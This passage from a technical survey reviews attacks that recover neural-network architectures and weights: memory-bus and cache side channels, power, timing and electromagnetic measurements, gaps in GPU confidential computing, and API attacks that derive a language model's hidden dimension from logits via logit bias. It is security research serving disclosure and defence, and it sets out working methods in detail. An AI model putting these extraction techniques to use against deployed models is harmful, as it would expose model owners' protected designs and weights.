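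In one attack, researchers recorded how long each GPU program ran, how much data it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its input was produced. They trained a recognizer on 8,500 randomly generated networks to turn these measurements into a list of layers. It made fewer than two mistakes per 100 layers on VGG19, a network with a simple chain of layers, and about 13 on NASNet-Large, whose layers have many more connections. Adding 30% random noise to the measured amounts of data doubled the error rate from 8% to 16% on random networks held back from training. Once the layers are listed, the attacker reconstructs their connections from memory regions that are written and later read, and estimates their dimensions from the amount of data.

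Hu and colleagues also tested whether knowing the architecture helps an attacker fool the network. When they altered images using typical published architectures in place of the secret one, the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 14.6–25.5% of the time. When they used the recovered architecture, the rate rose to 75.9%. Owners therefore have a security reason to hide a design, besides commercial secrecy.

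The attack needs only addresses, transfer sizes and timing, and Hu and colleagues say it works even when the data is encrypted. But they took these measurements with nvprof, NVIDIA's profiling software, on an older K40 GPU, rather than by probing the wires. Their recognizer can identify only seven types of layer, so it would mislabel a new type. That new layer may be the part of the design the owner most wants to protect, although the sizes of its inputs and outputs might still be visible.

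In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) observed traffic inside the chip, counting the numbers that pass between an accelerator's buffer and its arithmetic units. In one common type of accelerator, the first output of AlexNet's first layer appears after 363 weight reads. Each output needs 3F² weights, where F is the filter width, so F must be 11 and the attacker doesn't have to consider 22 or 44. The distance between the addresses of the first two weight reads gives the stride of 4.

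This extra information left a single possible structure for each of the four networks Weerasena and Mishra tried, including AlexNet and the 28-layer YOLOv2. Hua, Zhang and Suh had been left with 24 possibilities for AlexNet and six for LeNet, the smallest of the four. Weerasena and Mishra got most of their results from a simulator and confirmed some on a programmable chip, building two hidden circuits into its design to take the measurements. A real attacker would need access to the chip's manufacturing, a very fine physical probe or compromised firmware. Encrypting the external memory wouldn't stop someone with that access, but few customers or cloud operators have it.

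### What NVIDIA's H100 protects

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. The GPU works with a TEE on the computer's main processor, usually a protected virtual machine. Data moves between them over PCIe, a connection the operator may be able to monitor. The sender encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the operator can read. The receiver copies the encrypted data and decrypts it.

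The H100's design blocks several of the earlier attacks. According to Microsoft's 2024 presentation *Confidential Computing*, a firewall keeps the main processor out of the GPU's protected memory, and data can leave that memory only in encrypted form. In confidential mode, the GPU also turns off all its performance counters to prevent side channels, so an attacker can't just run a profiler the way Hu and colleagues did.

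Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 does not encrypt the contents of its memory. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA relies on this to keep probes out. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain that opening the package to reach the wires between memory and processor is difficult and may well destroy the GPU. Their study and NVIDIA's security model both exclude such attacks. A customer who could read the wires would see the weights as well as the addresses, and so would learn more than the architecture.

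Links between GPUs are another gap. A large model often needs several GPUs, which exchange data over fast connections called NVLink. Gu and colleagues report that when several H100s work together, NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. When a Transformer is divided among GPUs in the usual way, the GPUs exchange partial results in every layer, and each token's share of an exchange is a vector whose length is the hidden dimension. Someone who could tap NVLink might therefore infer the number of layers from the number of exchanges, and the hidden dimension from the size of the exchanges. They could also read the intermediate results.

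### Commands and timing on the H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined how data moves between the protected virtual machine and a single H100. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's software, recorded the messages and looked at what an operator could read in the staging buffers.

The software sends management commands through a queue to a small control processor on the GPU. It encrypts the commands, but not the headers and pointers that organize the queue. An operator can find the queue by searching memory for an address table whose first entry is the table's own address. The operator can then see which queue entries are active and how many pieces each command occupies. Gu and colleagues say that a command with more than one piece can be identified "with high accuracy" from this number. An operator could also make the GPU skip or repeat commands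 by changing the pointers.

Gu and colleagues also found a timing leak. They recorded 4,394 data transfers between the virtual machine and the control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an operator who timed them could tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers recommended encrypting the queue information and making the transfers take constant time, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

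None of this recovers a network's architecture. The control processor mainly manages the GPU's resources, and its commands don't necessarily correspond to layers. Two transfer sizes also reveal much less than the exact addresses that Hua, Zhang and Suh had. Gu and colleagues write that encryption has made the earlier bus attacks "more challenging", and they don't claim to have repeated them.

Gu and colleagues couldn't inspect the most relevant traffic, which passes through CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs. CUDA handles the weights, the code for each operation, and the instructions to start it. An observer who could follow these instructions might see each layer begin and end. CUDA's core software isn't public, so the researchers could only see which encryption keys it used and reason about what it ought to protect. They marked its confidentiality as unknown, so it is still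 unclear whether an H100 reveals a network's architecture to the operator.

The GPU's protection also depends on the virtual machine, which holds the code and weights before sending them to the GPU. Gu and colleagues list several published attacks on the AMD and Intel technologies that protect the virtual machine. An operator who succeeded with one of these attacks could read the architecture directly, without a side channel.

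### What changed with Blackwell

NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, Blackwell, encrypts traffic over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid confirm that the B200 does this and also encrypts PCIe copies and the command channel. In confidential mode, NVIDIA restricts precise timers and profiling tools to prevent leaks. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and didn't test whether any of these protections would withstand an attack.

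| What an operator might observe | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Copies between the virtual machine and the GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer |
| Management commands | Contents encrypted, queue information readable | Encrypted command channel |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted, inside the package | Encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, less clear for the B200 |

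Sources differ about the memory of the largest Blackwell GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid describe data in the B200's memory as encrypted, but they don't include memory among the encrypted connections whose overhead they measured. NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, a server card from the same generation, encrypts traffic to its external memory. This card's memory chips sit outside the GPU package, much like those in the 2018 attack. Encrypting the contents wouldn't hide the addresses from a probe on the wires between the GPU and its memory, so the card may be more exposed to that attack than an H100, whose memory is harder to reach.

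Encryption also leaves the amount of data visible. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests on a B200, the software decrypted about eight gibibytes from the GPU in 17,505 pieces of roughly 517 kilobytes, the size of the staging buffer. If it loads weights the same way, the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3 8B would arrive in about 30,000 pieces, and an operator who counted them could estimate the model's size. Pauses or shorter pieces might also show where one matrix ends and the next begins, though none of these studies tested this.

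The number of GPU instructions could be more informative. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a 36-layer Transformer. For every token, it sends the GPU about 181 instructions: five matrix multiplications per layer and one at the end. In confidential mode, each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer, which they attribute to the encrypted command channel. If an operator could count the instructions and saw 180 of them in a repeating pattern of five, they could infer that the model has 36 layers.

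Owners can also gain speed by sending fewer instructions. NVIDIA's software can record all the operations for a token as a single "graph", which the GPU then runs after one instruction. In the test program, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. An operator would then be able to count only the tokens, so the fastest configuration probably also reveals less, although the time per token would still depend on the size of the network.

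Blackwell is also meant to support Trusted I/O, which lets the GPU read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. This would remove the staging buffer, where the operator can most easily observe the transfers. Gu and colleagues report that both the H100 and Blackwell still used staging buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux added its first support for the underlying PCIe encryption in February 2026.

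### What companies promise to keep secret

NVIDIA promises to protect more than the weights. It says on its developer site that confidential computing on the H100 protects "both code and data". NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, protects its GPUs' execution, memory and register states and isolates models, training data and prompts. These promises cover the architecture as long as it stays inside the protected region, because it has to be somewhere in the code or the data. They don't necessarily cover what an observer can infer from sizes and timing.

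The companies that deploy AI models on this hardware tend to describe what they protect more loosely. Google and NVIDIA presented the on-premises version of Gemini as protecting users' prompts and Google's model. OPAQUE's standard, described earlier, controls who can decrypt the weights. An owner who also wants to hide the architecture would have to include the configuration file and any custom code in the encrypted package, and make sure the approved software doesn't log layer names or dimensions.

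Attestation can make the architecture harder to hide. Users may want proof that the software won't leak their prompts, and the most convincing proof is to publish the code and have the hardware confirm that it is running. If the code defines the network, publishing it reveals the architecture. The owner can avoid this by publishing a general-purpose program and sending it an encrypted list of layers along with the weights. This works well for a network made of familiar parts, but a new kind of layer needs new code, and the owner would have to publish that code or ask users to trust a program they can't inspect.

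## Timing, power and electromagnetic signals from the chip

A chip takes time, draws power and gives off weak radio waves as it computes each layer, even if every number that leaves it is encrypted. Larger layers need more arithmetic, so someone who measures these effects can learn about the architecture without reading any data. On a small Google chip, researchers identified almost every layer setting of 18 image-recognition networks this way. The results for language models on GPUs are much weaker. In the studies described below, researchers could at most pick out such a model from a short list, and none reported testing a GPU with confidential computing switched on.

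These signals matter mainly for trusted hardware. In homomorphic and multi-party protocols, whoever runs the network usually has the circuit already, so measuring the signals would reveal little more.

### How layers differ from the outside

In the digit network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs, the first layer needs 784 × 128 = 100,352 multiplications and the second needs 128 × 10 = 1,280. On a chip that multiplied at a constant speed, the first layer would take about 78 times as long as the second. Retraining the network would change the weights but not these times. If an observer knew that the pictures had 784 pixels and could work out the number of multiplications in the first layer from its time, they could divide 100,352 by 784 to find the 128 hidden units.

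Real chips are less regular because starting a layer takes some time whatever its size, and a small layer may use only part of the chip. But each type of layer uses the hardware differently. A convolutional layer reuses the same few weights many times per picture, while a fully connected layer uses each weight only once. The chip runs the layers in a fixed order, so a recording of its activity follows the same order.

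*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes how a network's layers correspond to matrix multiplications. Most machine-learning software passes its heaviest computations to a math library as multiplications of matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). A fully connected layer takes one multiplication, and its weight matrix has a row for each input and a column for each output. The digit network has two such layers, so it would call the library twice, with weight matrices of 784 by 128 and 128 by 10. Anyone who saw the number of calls and the sizes of the matrices would know the network's layout.

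Software usually turns a convolutional layer into a matrix multiplication too, by copying each patch of the picture into a column of a larger matrix. If the layer's input has D channels and its filters are R numbers wide, this matrix has D × R² rows. The first layer's channels are the picture's colors, and each later layer has one channel for every filter in the layer before it. An observer who works through the layers in order therefore knows D already and can calculate

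R = √(rows / D).

For the first layer of AlexNet, the matrix has 363 rows, the same number that gave Weerasena and Mishra the filter width of 11.

### Sharing a machine with the network

Yan and colleagues obtained the matrix sizes from a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. The math library splits large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The block sizes are public or easy to work out, so a program that can detect when the library starts each block can estimate a matrix's size by counting the blocks. For example, if the library handled 100 rows at a time and the program counted eight blocks, the matrix would have between 701 and 800 rows.

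Yan and colleagues tested this on two image-recognition networks. With the open-source library OpenBLAS, they reduced the number of possible architectures for the distinct layers of VGG-16 from 5.4 trillion to 16. For ResNet-50, which has many more connections, they reduced it from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512.

The starting figures depend on what the researchers considered a reasonable design. They allowed 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter widths for each convolutional layer, or 352 combinations per layer. VGG-16 has five distinct convolutional layers, so there are 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, possible designs. This calculation treats the number and types of layers as known, although the attack can also recover the number of layers by counting multiplications. It also assumes that the number of filters is always a multiple of 64, so a network with any other number of filters would not be among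 the 16 remaining candidates.

Yan and colleagues used two methods to watch the cache. One requires the observer and the network to share pages of memory, which an encrypted virtual machine would normally prevent. The other needs only a shared cache. It worked just as well when the network used OpenBLAS, but with a closed-source Intel library it left 1,936 candidate architectures for VGG-16 and 5.7 × 10¹⁵ for ResNet-50. Both the attacker and the network ran as ordinary programs, so these tests don't show whether the method would work against a trusted execution environment.

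Large models usually run on GPUs, which have sensors for power and temperature. Cloud customers can often read these sensors without special privileges. NVIDIA's software can divide a GPU among several customers, but the readings still cover the whole chip. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used these readings to identify Transformers running in another customer's share of an NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU. They took about seven readings per second for two minutes at a time and trained a small neural network to identify the Transformer from each recording.

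The researchers' classifier always found the correct number of attention heads in nine Transformers they had built themselves. It found the correct number of layers for every model with 8 or 32 heads, and 96.25% of the time for the four models with 16 heads. For eight published language models, it identified the family, such as T5, with an average accuracy of 89%. It then distinguished the members of two families without error.

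The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound because one of the two families, from Meta, contributed only two models, one with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers and the other with 24 of each. For that family, the classifier only had to choose between two layer counts, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Seven readings per second are also too few to show individual layers in a fast model, so the classifier must have relied on the overall level and pattern of power use. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not recover the hidden dimension.

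Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA, which replied that customers should turn off these readings for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. This would stop another cloud customer from using the sensors, but the machine's owner could still attach a meter to the power cable, which the researchers didn't test.

A network spread over several GPUs also produces traffic between them. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) ran a program on a neighboring GPU and measured how much the program's NVLink transfers slowed down when another program used the same link. Where the GPU's driver allowed it, they also read counters that add up all users' traffic. They tried to recognize eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks that were being trained, from a simple regression model to ResNet-50.

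Zhang and colleagues' best F1 score, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed identifications, was 97.78%, on two V100 GPUs in Google's cloud. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. When they used only the delays, the best score on Google's machine fell from 96.77% with two GPUs to 89.17% with four and 73.41% with eight. On an older machine with P100 GPUs, the score was about 82% with either two or eight GPUs. They left the details of individual layers to future work.

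Blackwell's encryption of NVLink would hide the contents of these transfers but not necessarily the delays. An owner could block this method by reserving all the linked GPUs for the protected network, because the observer would then have no neighboring GPU to measure from.

GPUs without a direct link still share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a program on one GPU can detect a language model on another by timing its own reads from main memory. The reads take slightly longer when the model writes to many different parts of that memory. On one workstation, they took about 6 nanoseconds longer than the usual 872.

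The reads stay slow for as long as the model is generating an answer, so the observer can estimate how many tokens the answer contains. Song and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their estimates correlated with the true lengths at 0.95 or higher when the program could detect where each request began and ended, which it did in six of nine test runs with the larger models. In some cases the observer could also tell that a model had refused a request, because the refusal was shorter than a normal answer.

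None of these measurements recovered any part of the architecture. The closest test used artificial workloads that occupied five different amounts of main memory, and the observer identified the right amount 42% of the time, versus 20% by guessing. The leaks from real models came from setups that constantly moved data between the GPU and main memory, for example because they kept some of the weights in main memory. When Song and colleagues tried a common production setup, vLLM with LMCache, the observer did no better than chance at detecting whether the model was active.

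### Measuring close to the chip

Someone with physical access can hold a small probe over the chip and record its electromagnetic emissions in far more detail than a built-in sensor provides. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) notes that smart cameras, drones and similar devices are especially exposed because attackers can often get hold of them. A server on a customer's premises is exposed for the same reason if the customer is the party the network's owner distrusts.

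*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin, Jap and Picek, 2019), an early study of this kind, tested two simple microcontrollers. According to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), *CSI NN* recovered the number of layers, the number of units, the activation functions and the weights of fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, it recovered the weights but not settings such as the filter width or the stride.

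Kurian and colleagues studied Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running small networks in devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board, placed a probe over the most active part of the chip and recorded its emissions while a network ran. They assumed the attacker could run other networks on the same device and knew which software the device used. The chip's internal design was secret, and the attack didn't require seeing the network's answers.

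Their method identifies one layer at a time. The researchers ran many possible first layers on the chip and chose the one whose emissions best matched the start of the recording. They then kept that layer fixed and tried candidates for the second. Each layer had 5,530 possible combinations of type, size, stride, padding and activation function. For MobileNet V1, which has 28 layers, this meant about 155,000 comparisons. Trying every combination of layers would have required 5,530²⁸ comparisons.

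Across 18 vision models, the method correctly identified an average of 99.91% of the settings, and it made no mistakes on 14 of the models. In one error, it estimated that a layer with 965 units had 963. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest network, with 242 layers, would take about a month. NC State, the researchers' university, says they disclosed the vulnerability to Google.

The emissions did not fully reveal how the layers connect. When a network added the outputs of two layers, the recording showed the addition and the layer just before it, but not which earlier layer supplied the other input. Kurian and colleagues assumed that an attacker would guess this connection correctly. They found that a wrong guess wouldn't affect the identification of later layers.

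In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) moved from small accelerators to GPUs, but they mainly wanted the weights and assumed the attacker already knew the architecture. With a probe close to an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They also placed an antenna up to a meter from a desktop RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, with a pane of glass in between.

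At that distance, Horvath and colleagues could detect some information about individual weights, but only under favorable conditions. They assumed the attacker knew the first seven weights in a group, then ranked 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one matrix and near the top for two others. They say this isn't yet a practical attack. The antenna recordings showed the number of generated tokens much more clearly, because each token requires another pass through the model. The passes took longer when the GPU processed more requests at once.

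| Study | Target | Observer's access | Recovered | Result | Candidates known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on an Intel processor | Program on the same processor | Layer count, types and sizes | 16 and 512 candidates left | Range of settings for each layer |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Transformers on an A40 GPU | Another customer reading power and temperature | Model family, number of layers or heads | 89% for language-model families, up to 100% for layers and heads | Yes, a short list of models |
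| Zhang and colleagues | Ten neural networks and eight simulations on two to eight GPUs | Program on a linked GPU | Which program was running | F1 score up to 97.78% | Yes, 18 programs |
| Song and colleagues | Language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | Program on another GPU in the server | Answer length and some refusals, no architecture | Correlation of 0.95 or more when requests were separable | Not applicable |
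| Batina and colleagues | Small networks on microcontrollers | Probe near the chip | Layer count, widths, activation functions and weights | No accuracy figure given here | Limited range of layer settings |
| Kurian and colleagues | 18 vision models on an Edge TPU | Probe over the chip, able to run other networks on it | Layer count, types and settings, but not all connections | 99.91% on average | 5,530 settings for each layer |
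| Horvath and colleagues | Two-layer network on a Jetson, Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090 | Probe near the chip, or antenna up to a meter away | Weights on the Jetson, token count and traces of weights on the RTX 4090 | All 288 first-layer weights on the Jetson | Yes, architecture assumed known |

### Recognizing a known design and discovering a new one

These studies solve two different problems. Zhang et al. and Chaudhuri et al. trained a program on recordings of every network on a list, then used it to identify which one was running. The other problem is to discover an architecture that isn't on any list. An owner with a secret architecture has to worry about discovery, because nobody outside the company has a copy of the network to make the recordings that classification needs.

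A classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on. None of the nine Transformers that Chaudhuri and colleagues built had 60 layers, so their classifier would assign a recording of a 60-layer model to one of those nine, perhaps with high confidence. Its accuracy on the nine doesn't show how well it would estimate the number of layers in a model outside that set.

The attacks also recover very different amounts of information. Identifying one of 18 equally likely programs provides log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, equivalent to the answers to just over four yes-or-no questions. Identifying one of 5,530 settings for a layer provides 12.4 bits, which comes to 348 bits for the 28 layers of MobileNet V1. Yan and colleagues gained about 38 bits by reducing 5.4 trillion candidates to 16. Kurian and colleagues recovered far more of each network, even though the two scores, 97.78% and 99.91%,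 are similar.

Kurian and colleagues' method comes closest to discovering an architecture. It can recover a network that nobody outside the company has seen, provided that each layer uses settings on the attacker's list of candidates. The attacker would first have to add any new type of layer to that list. If no candidate matched part of a recording, the attacker would still know where the unfamiliar layer was and roughly how long it ran. An expert might be able to work out the rest, but Kurian and colleagues did not test this.

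In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong (2020) also considers new architectures harder to reconstruct when the attacker doesn't know the computational graph, the map of which operation feeds into which. The paper concerns networks designed by automated search, which companies may want to keep secret because the search is expensive. In an article about the work, Hong and Davinroy describe an adversary who steals a unique architecture "accurately within an hour".

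Some recent designs would be hard to interpret even from a perfect recording. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers and sends the data through 28 of them twice. An observer counting layers as they ran would get 106 and could mistake the repeated block for another 28 layers of the same shape. If the observer could estimate the total size of the weights from data transfers, that would help distinguish repeated layers from additional ones.

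Mixture-of-experts models present a similar problem. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so an observer could perhaps tell how much work the chip did for one token without learning how many other experts the model had.

### Large models and confidential computing

Evidence on large language models is limited. Song and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters but did not recover any architectures. Chaudhuri and colleagues identified Transformers, but the largest published language models on their list had about three billion parameters and ran on a single GPU. Zhang and colleagues used as many as eight GPUs, but only for small or older networks. None of these studies reconstructed the architecture of a large language model running on several GPUs.

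Large GPUs are harder to measure than the chips in the most successful studies because they run thousands of calculations at once, and their emissions overlap. Mohammadi and colleagues also list scheduling, compiler optimizations and changes in numerical precision as sources of noise. Kurian and colleagues needed a heat sink removed, and Horvath and colleagues warn that removing one from a card like the RTX 4090 can easily damage the card unless it is suitably cooled.

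The repeated layers of a Transformer could help an attacker, though, because the attacker can combine many recordings of essentially the same layer. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this repetition makes Transformers easier to recognize than convolutional networks. Unlike a cloud customer who briefly shares a machine, a customer who runs a secret model on its own premises can also collect recordings for months and buy an identical GPU to record published models for comparison.

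Most of the hardware in these studies could not have run in NVIDIA's confidential mode, which was introduced with the H100. The P100, V100 and A40 are all older. Song and colleagues used newer Blackwell cards, including the RTX PRO 6000, but don't report turning the mode on. Its limits on timers and profiling tools should make software attacks harder, but nothing in its description suggests that it makes the chip draw the same power for every layer or hides the chip's emissions from an antenna.

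Confidential mode could change what Song and colleagues measured. They saw a clear signal only when a model wrote to many different parts of main memory, and none when copies passed through an intermediate buffer. Confidential mode passes data through such a buffer, which was only about 517 kilobytes in the B200 test described earlier, so it might remove the signal. But the main processor then has to decrypt the data and copy it into protected memory, and Song and colleagues found that heavy memory use by the processor causes the same kind of delay. Only a test in confidential mode could show which effect is stronger.

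## What answers and response times reveal

A user who can't observe the chip still receives the network's output and can time how long it took. Encrypting the weights doesn't change the answers users read, so a deployment reveals at least what such a user can work out. If a language model's answers include scores for enough tokens, the user can calculate its hidden dimension. Estimates of the number of layers are much rougher, and none of the studies described below recovered the attention design or most of the wiring.

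### Why scores reveal the hidden dimension

In its last step, a Transformer turns a vector of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension, into one logit for each token in its vocabulary. If g(p) is the last hidden vector for the prompt p, the logits are

z = W · g(p),

where the matrix W has one row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

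Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this difference to measure h from the outside. Suppose a user sends n prompts and places the n lists of logits side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. It can't exceed h:

Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors g(p₁), …, g(pₙ).

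Every column of Q is therefore a combination of the h columns of W, so rank(Q) ≤ h.

If W and H both have rank h, then Q does too. This is very likely once the user has sent more than h varied prompts.

Take a vocabulary of five tokens and h = 2, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 2). Two prompts with the hidden vectors (1, 1) and (2, 1) give the logits

(1, 1, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 3, 4).

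The user sees only the logits. For a third prompt, the first two logits are 4 and 3. To match them with a combination of the two earlier answers, the user solves a + 2b = 4 and a + b = 3. This gives a = 2 and b = 1, which predicts 7, 5 and 10 for the other three logits. If such predictions hold for every new prompt, the answers vary in only two independent ways, and the hidden dimension is 2.

Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every column of Q slightly independent of the rest. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular values, which measure how strongly the columns vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Rounding errors produce only tiny singular values, so the user can count the large ones that come before the sharpest drop in size. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the count was 2,047.

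Carlini and colleagues came within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768. They inspected the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that these varied in only 757 directions at its normal precision. At higher precision the vectors varied in all 768 directions, but very little in about a dozen of them. The method therefore measures the width a network effectively uses, which can be smaller than the width in its design.

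An owner can also make a network look wider. The researchers added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last matrix and fed them random noise, too weak to change the predictions much. The model then appeared to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

### Measurements of OpenAI's models

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface gave users log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens rather than all the logits. A log-probability equals the logit minus a number that is the same for every token in a given answer. Users could also apply a logit bias, which raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens.

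Together, these two features reveal the logits of unlikely tokens. The user adds a large bias B to token i, which lifts it into the top five, and compares it with a reference token R that was already there. If y stands for a log-probability in the answer, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

For example, if a bias of 40 gives token i a log-probability of −0.1 while R has −2.4, the original logit of i was 37.7 below that of R. Each query reveals the logits of four tokens relative to R. The user needs these values for only slightly more than h tokens, rather than the whole vocabulary, on each of slightly more than h prompts.

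Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

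OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. For under $20 in total, the researchers also recovered the last layer's weights, W, for ada and babbage, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix. The answers can't completely determine that matrix, because a change in the earlier layers can cancel a change in W.

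Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. The first reason is fairly weak, because babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

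The answers can also reveal how a model rescales its last hidden vector. LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, which removes one dimension. It then usually adds a constant vector, which hides the missing dimension. If the user subtracts the average answer from every answer, the constant vector cancels, and the rank of the set of answers falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues detected LayerNorm in ada and babbage this way. This detail is of little use by itself, since the choice between the two made little difference to efficiency in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

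The hidden dimension is also a small part of an architecture. If a user assumes it is a multiple of 128 and at most 16,384, it has 128 possible values, so learning the exact value provides seven bits of information. The electromagnetic attack on Google's Edge TPU provided far more. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. But it does help an outsider estimate a model's size and depth.

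### Models that return vectors

Commercial embedding models return a vector, or list of numbers, for each passage of text they are given. Search engines compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) studied one model from OpenAI, which returns 3,072 numbers, and one from Cohere, which returns 1,024. They suspected that Cohere's model was a variant of BERT large, an older public Transformer, because its vectors are the same length as BERT large's, it accepts at most 512 tokens, and Cohere had published a BERT-type tokenizer.

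The vector's length can differ from the hidden dimension. Tamber and colleagues trained an imitation of OpenAI's model from BERT base, which has a hidden dimension of 768, and used a final matrix to expand its vectors to 3,072 numbers. An observer could detect this with the rank argument, because the expanded vectors could vary in only about 768 directions.

The imitations cost less than $300 and came fairly close to the originals. On a standard set of search tests, OpenAI's model scored 52.5 and an imitation based on BERT large scored 46.7. Tamber and colleagues built the imitations without knowing the architecture of either commercial model. An owner therefore can't count on a hidden architecture to prevent others from copying much of what the model does.

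### One layer deeper

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer. Khilar (2026) examined why in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, using toy networks with a hidden dimension of 64 and assuming that the user sees every logit.

Khilar found that comparing two estimates of dimension gives a clue about the layer below. A nonlinear layer can bend a low-dimensional set of hidden vectors so that it spreads over many dimensions, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve but needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it. In one toy network, the inputs to the layer varied in only 8 ways, but the hidden vectors after it spanned 40 dimensions. Singular values alone gave an estimate of 40, but Khilar got 7 to 8 by looking at small neighborhoods of the hidden vectors, where the bending hardly matters. The gap indicates that a nonlinear layer is present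 and that little information passes through it.

A user can't determine the width of that layer from the answers. Khilar added two units that receive the same input and whose outputs cancel, which widened the layer from 32 units to 34 without changing any answer. At best, they could find the smallest layer that would produce the same answers. A user couldn't determine most of the weights either. Of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix, 1,792 could change without affecting the answers, because the inputs never varied in the directions that would have revealed a change.

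The inputs of a real language model may vary in many more directions, so the fraction of hidden weights could be quite different. But the argument about canceling units still applies, as it does to the do-nothing layers in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, because no number of queries can distinguish two architectures that always give the same answers.

### What companies' interfaces return in 2026

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Removing the log-probabilities alone wouldn't have stopped it. A user who can set a logit bias can increase it for an unlikely token until the model picks that token, then infer the token's logit from the bias needed. The most precise version of this method needed about 3.7 queries per logit. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing the logit bias was an effective defense, since nobody then knew how to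 recover full outputs without it.

Many interfaces have since become more restrictive. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) checked which models return log-probabilities and for how many tokens.

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities | Most tokens per answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | None |
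| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | None |
| All Claude models | Various | No | None |

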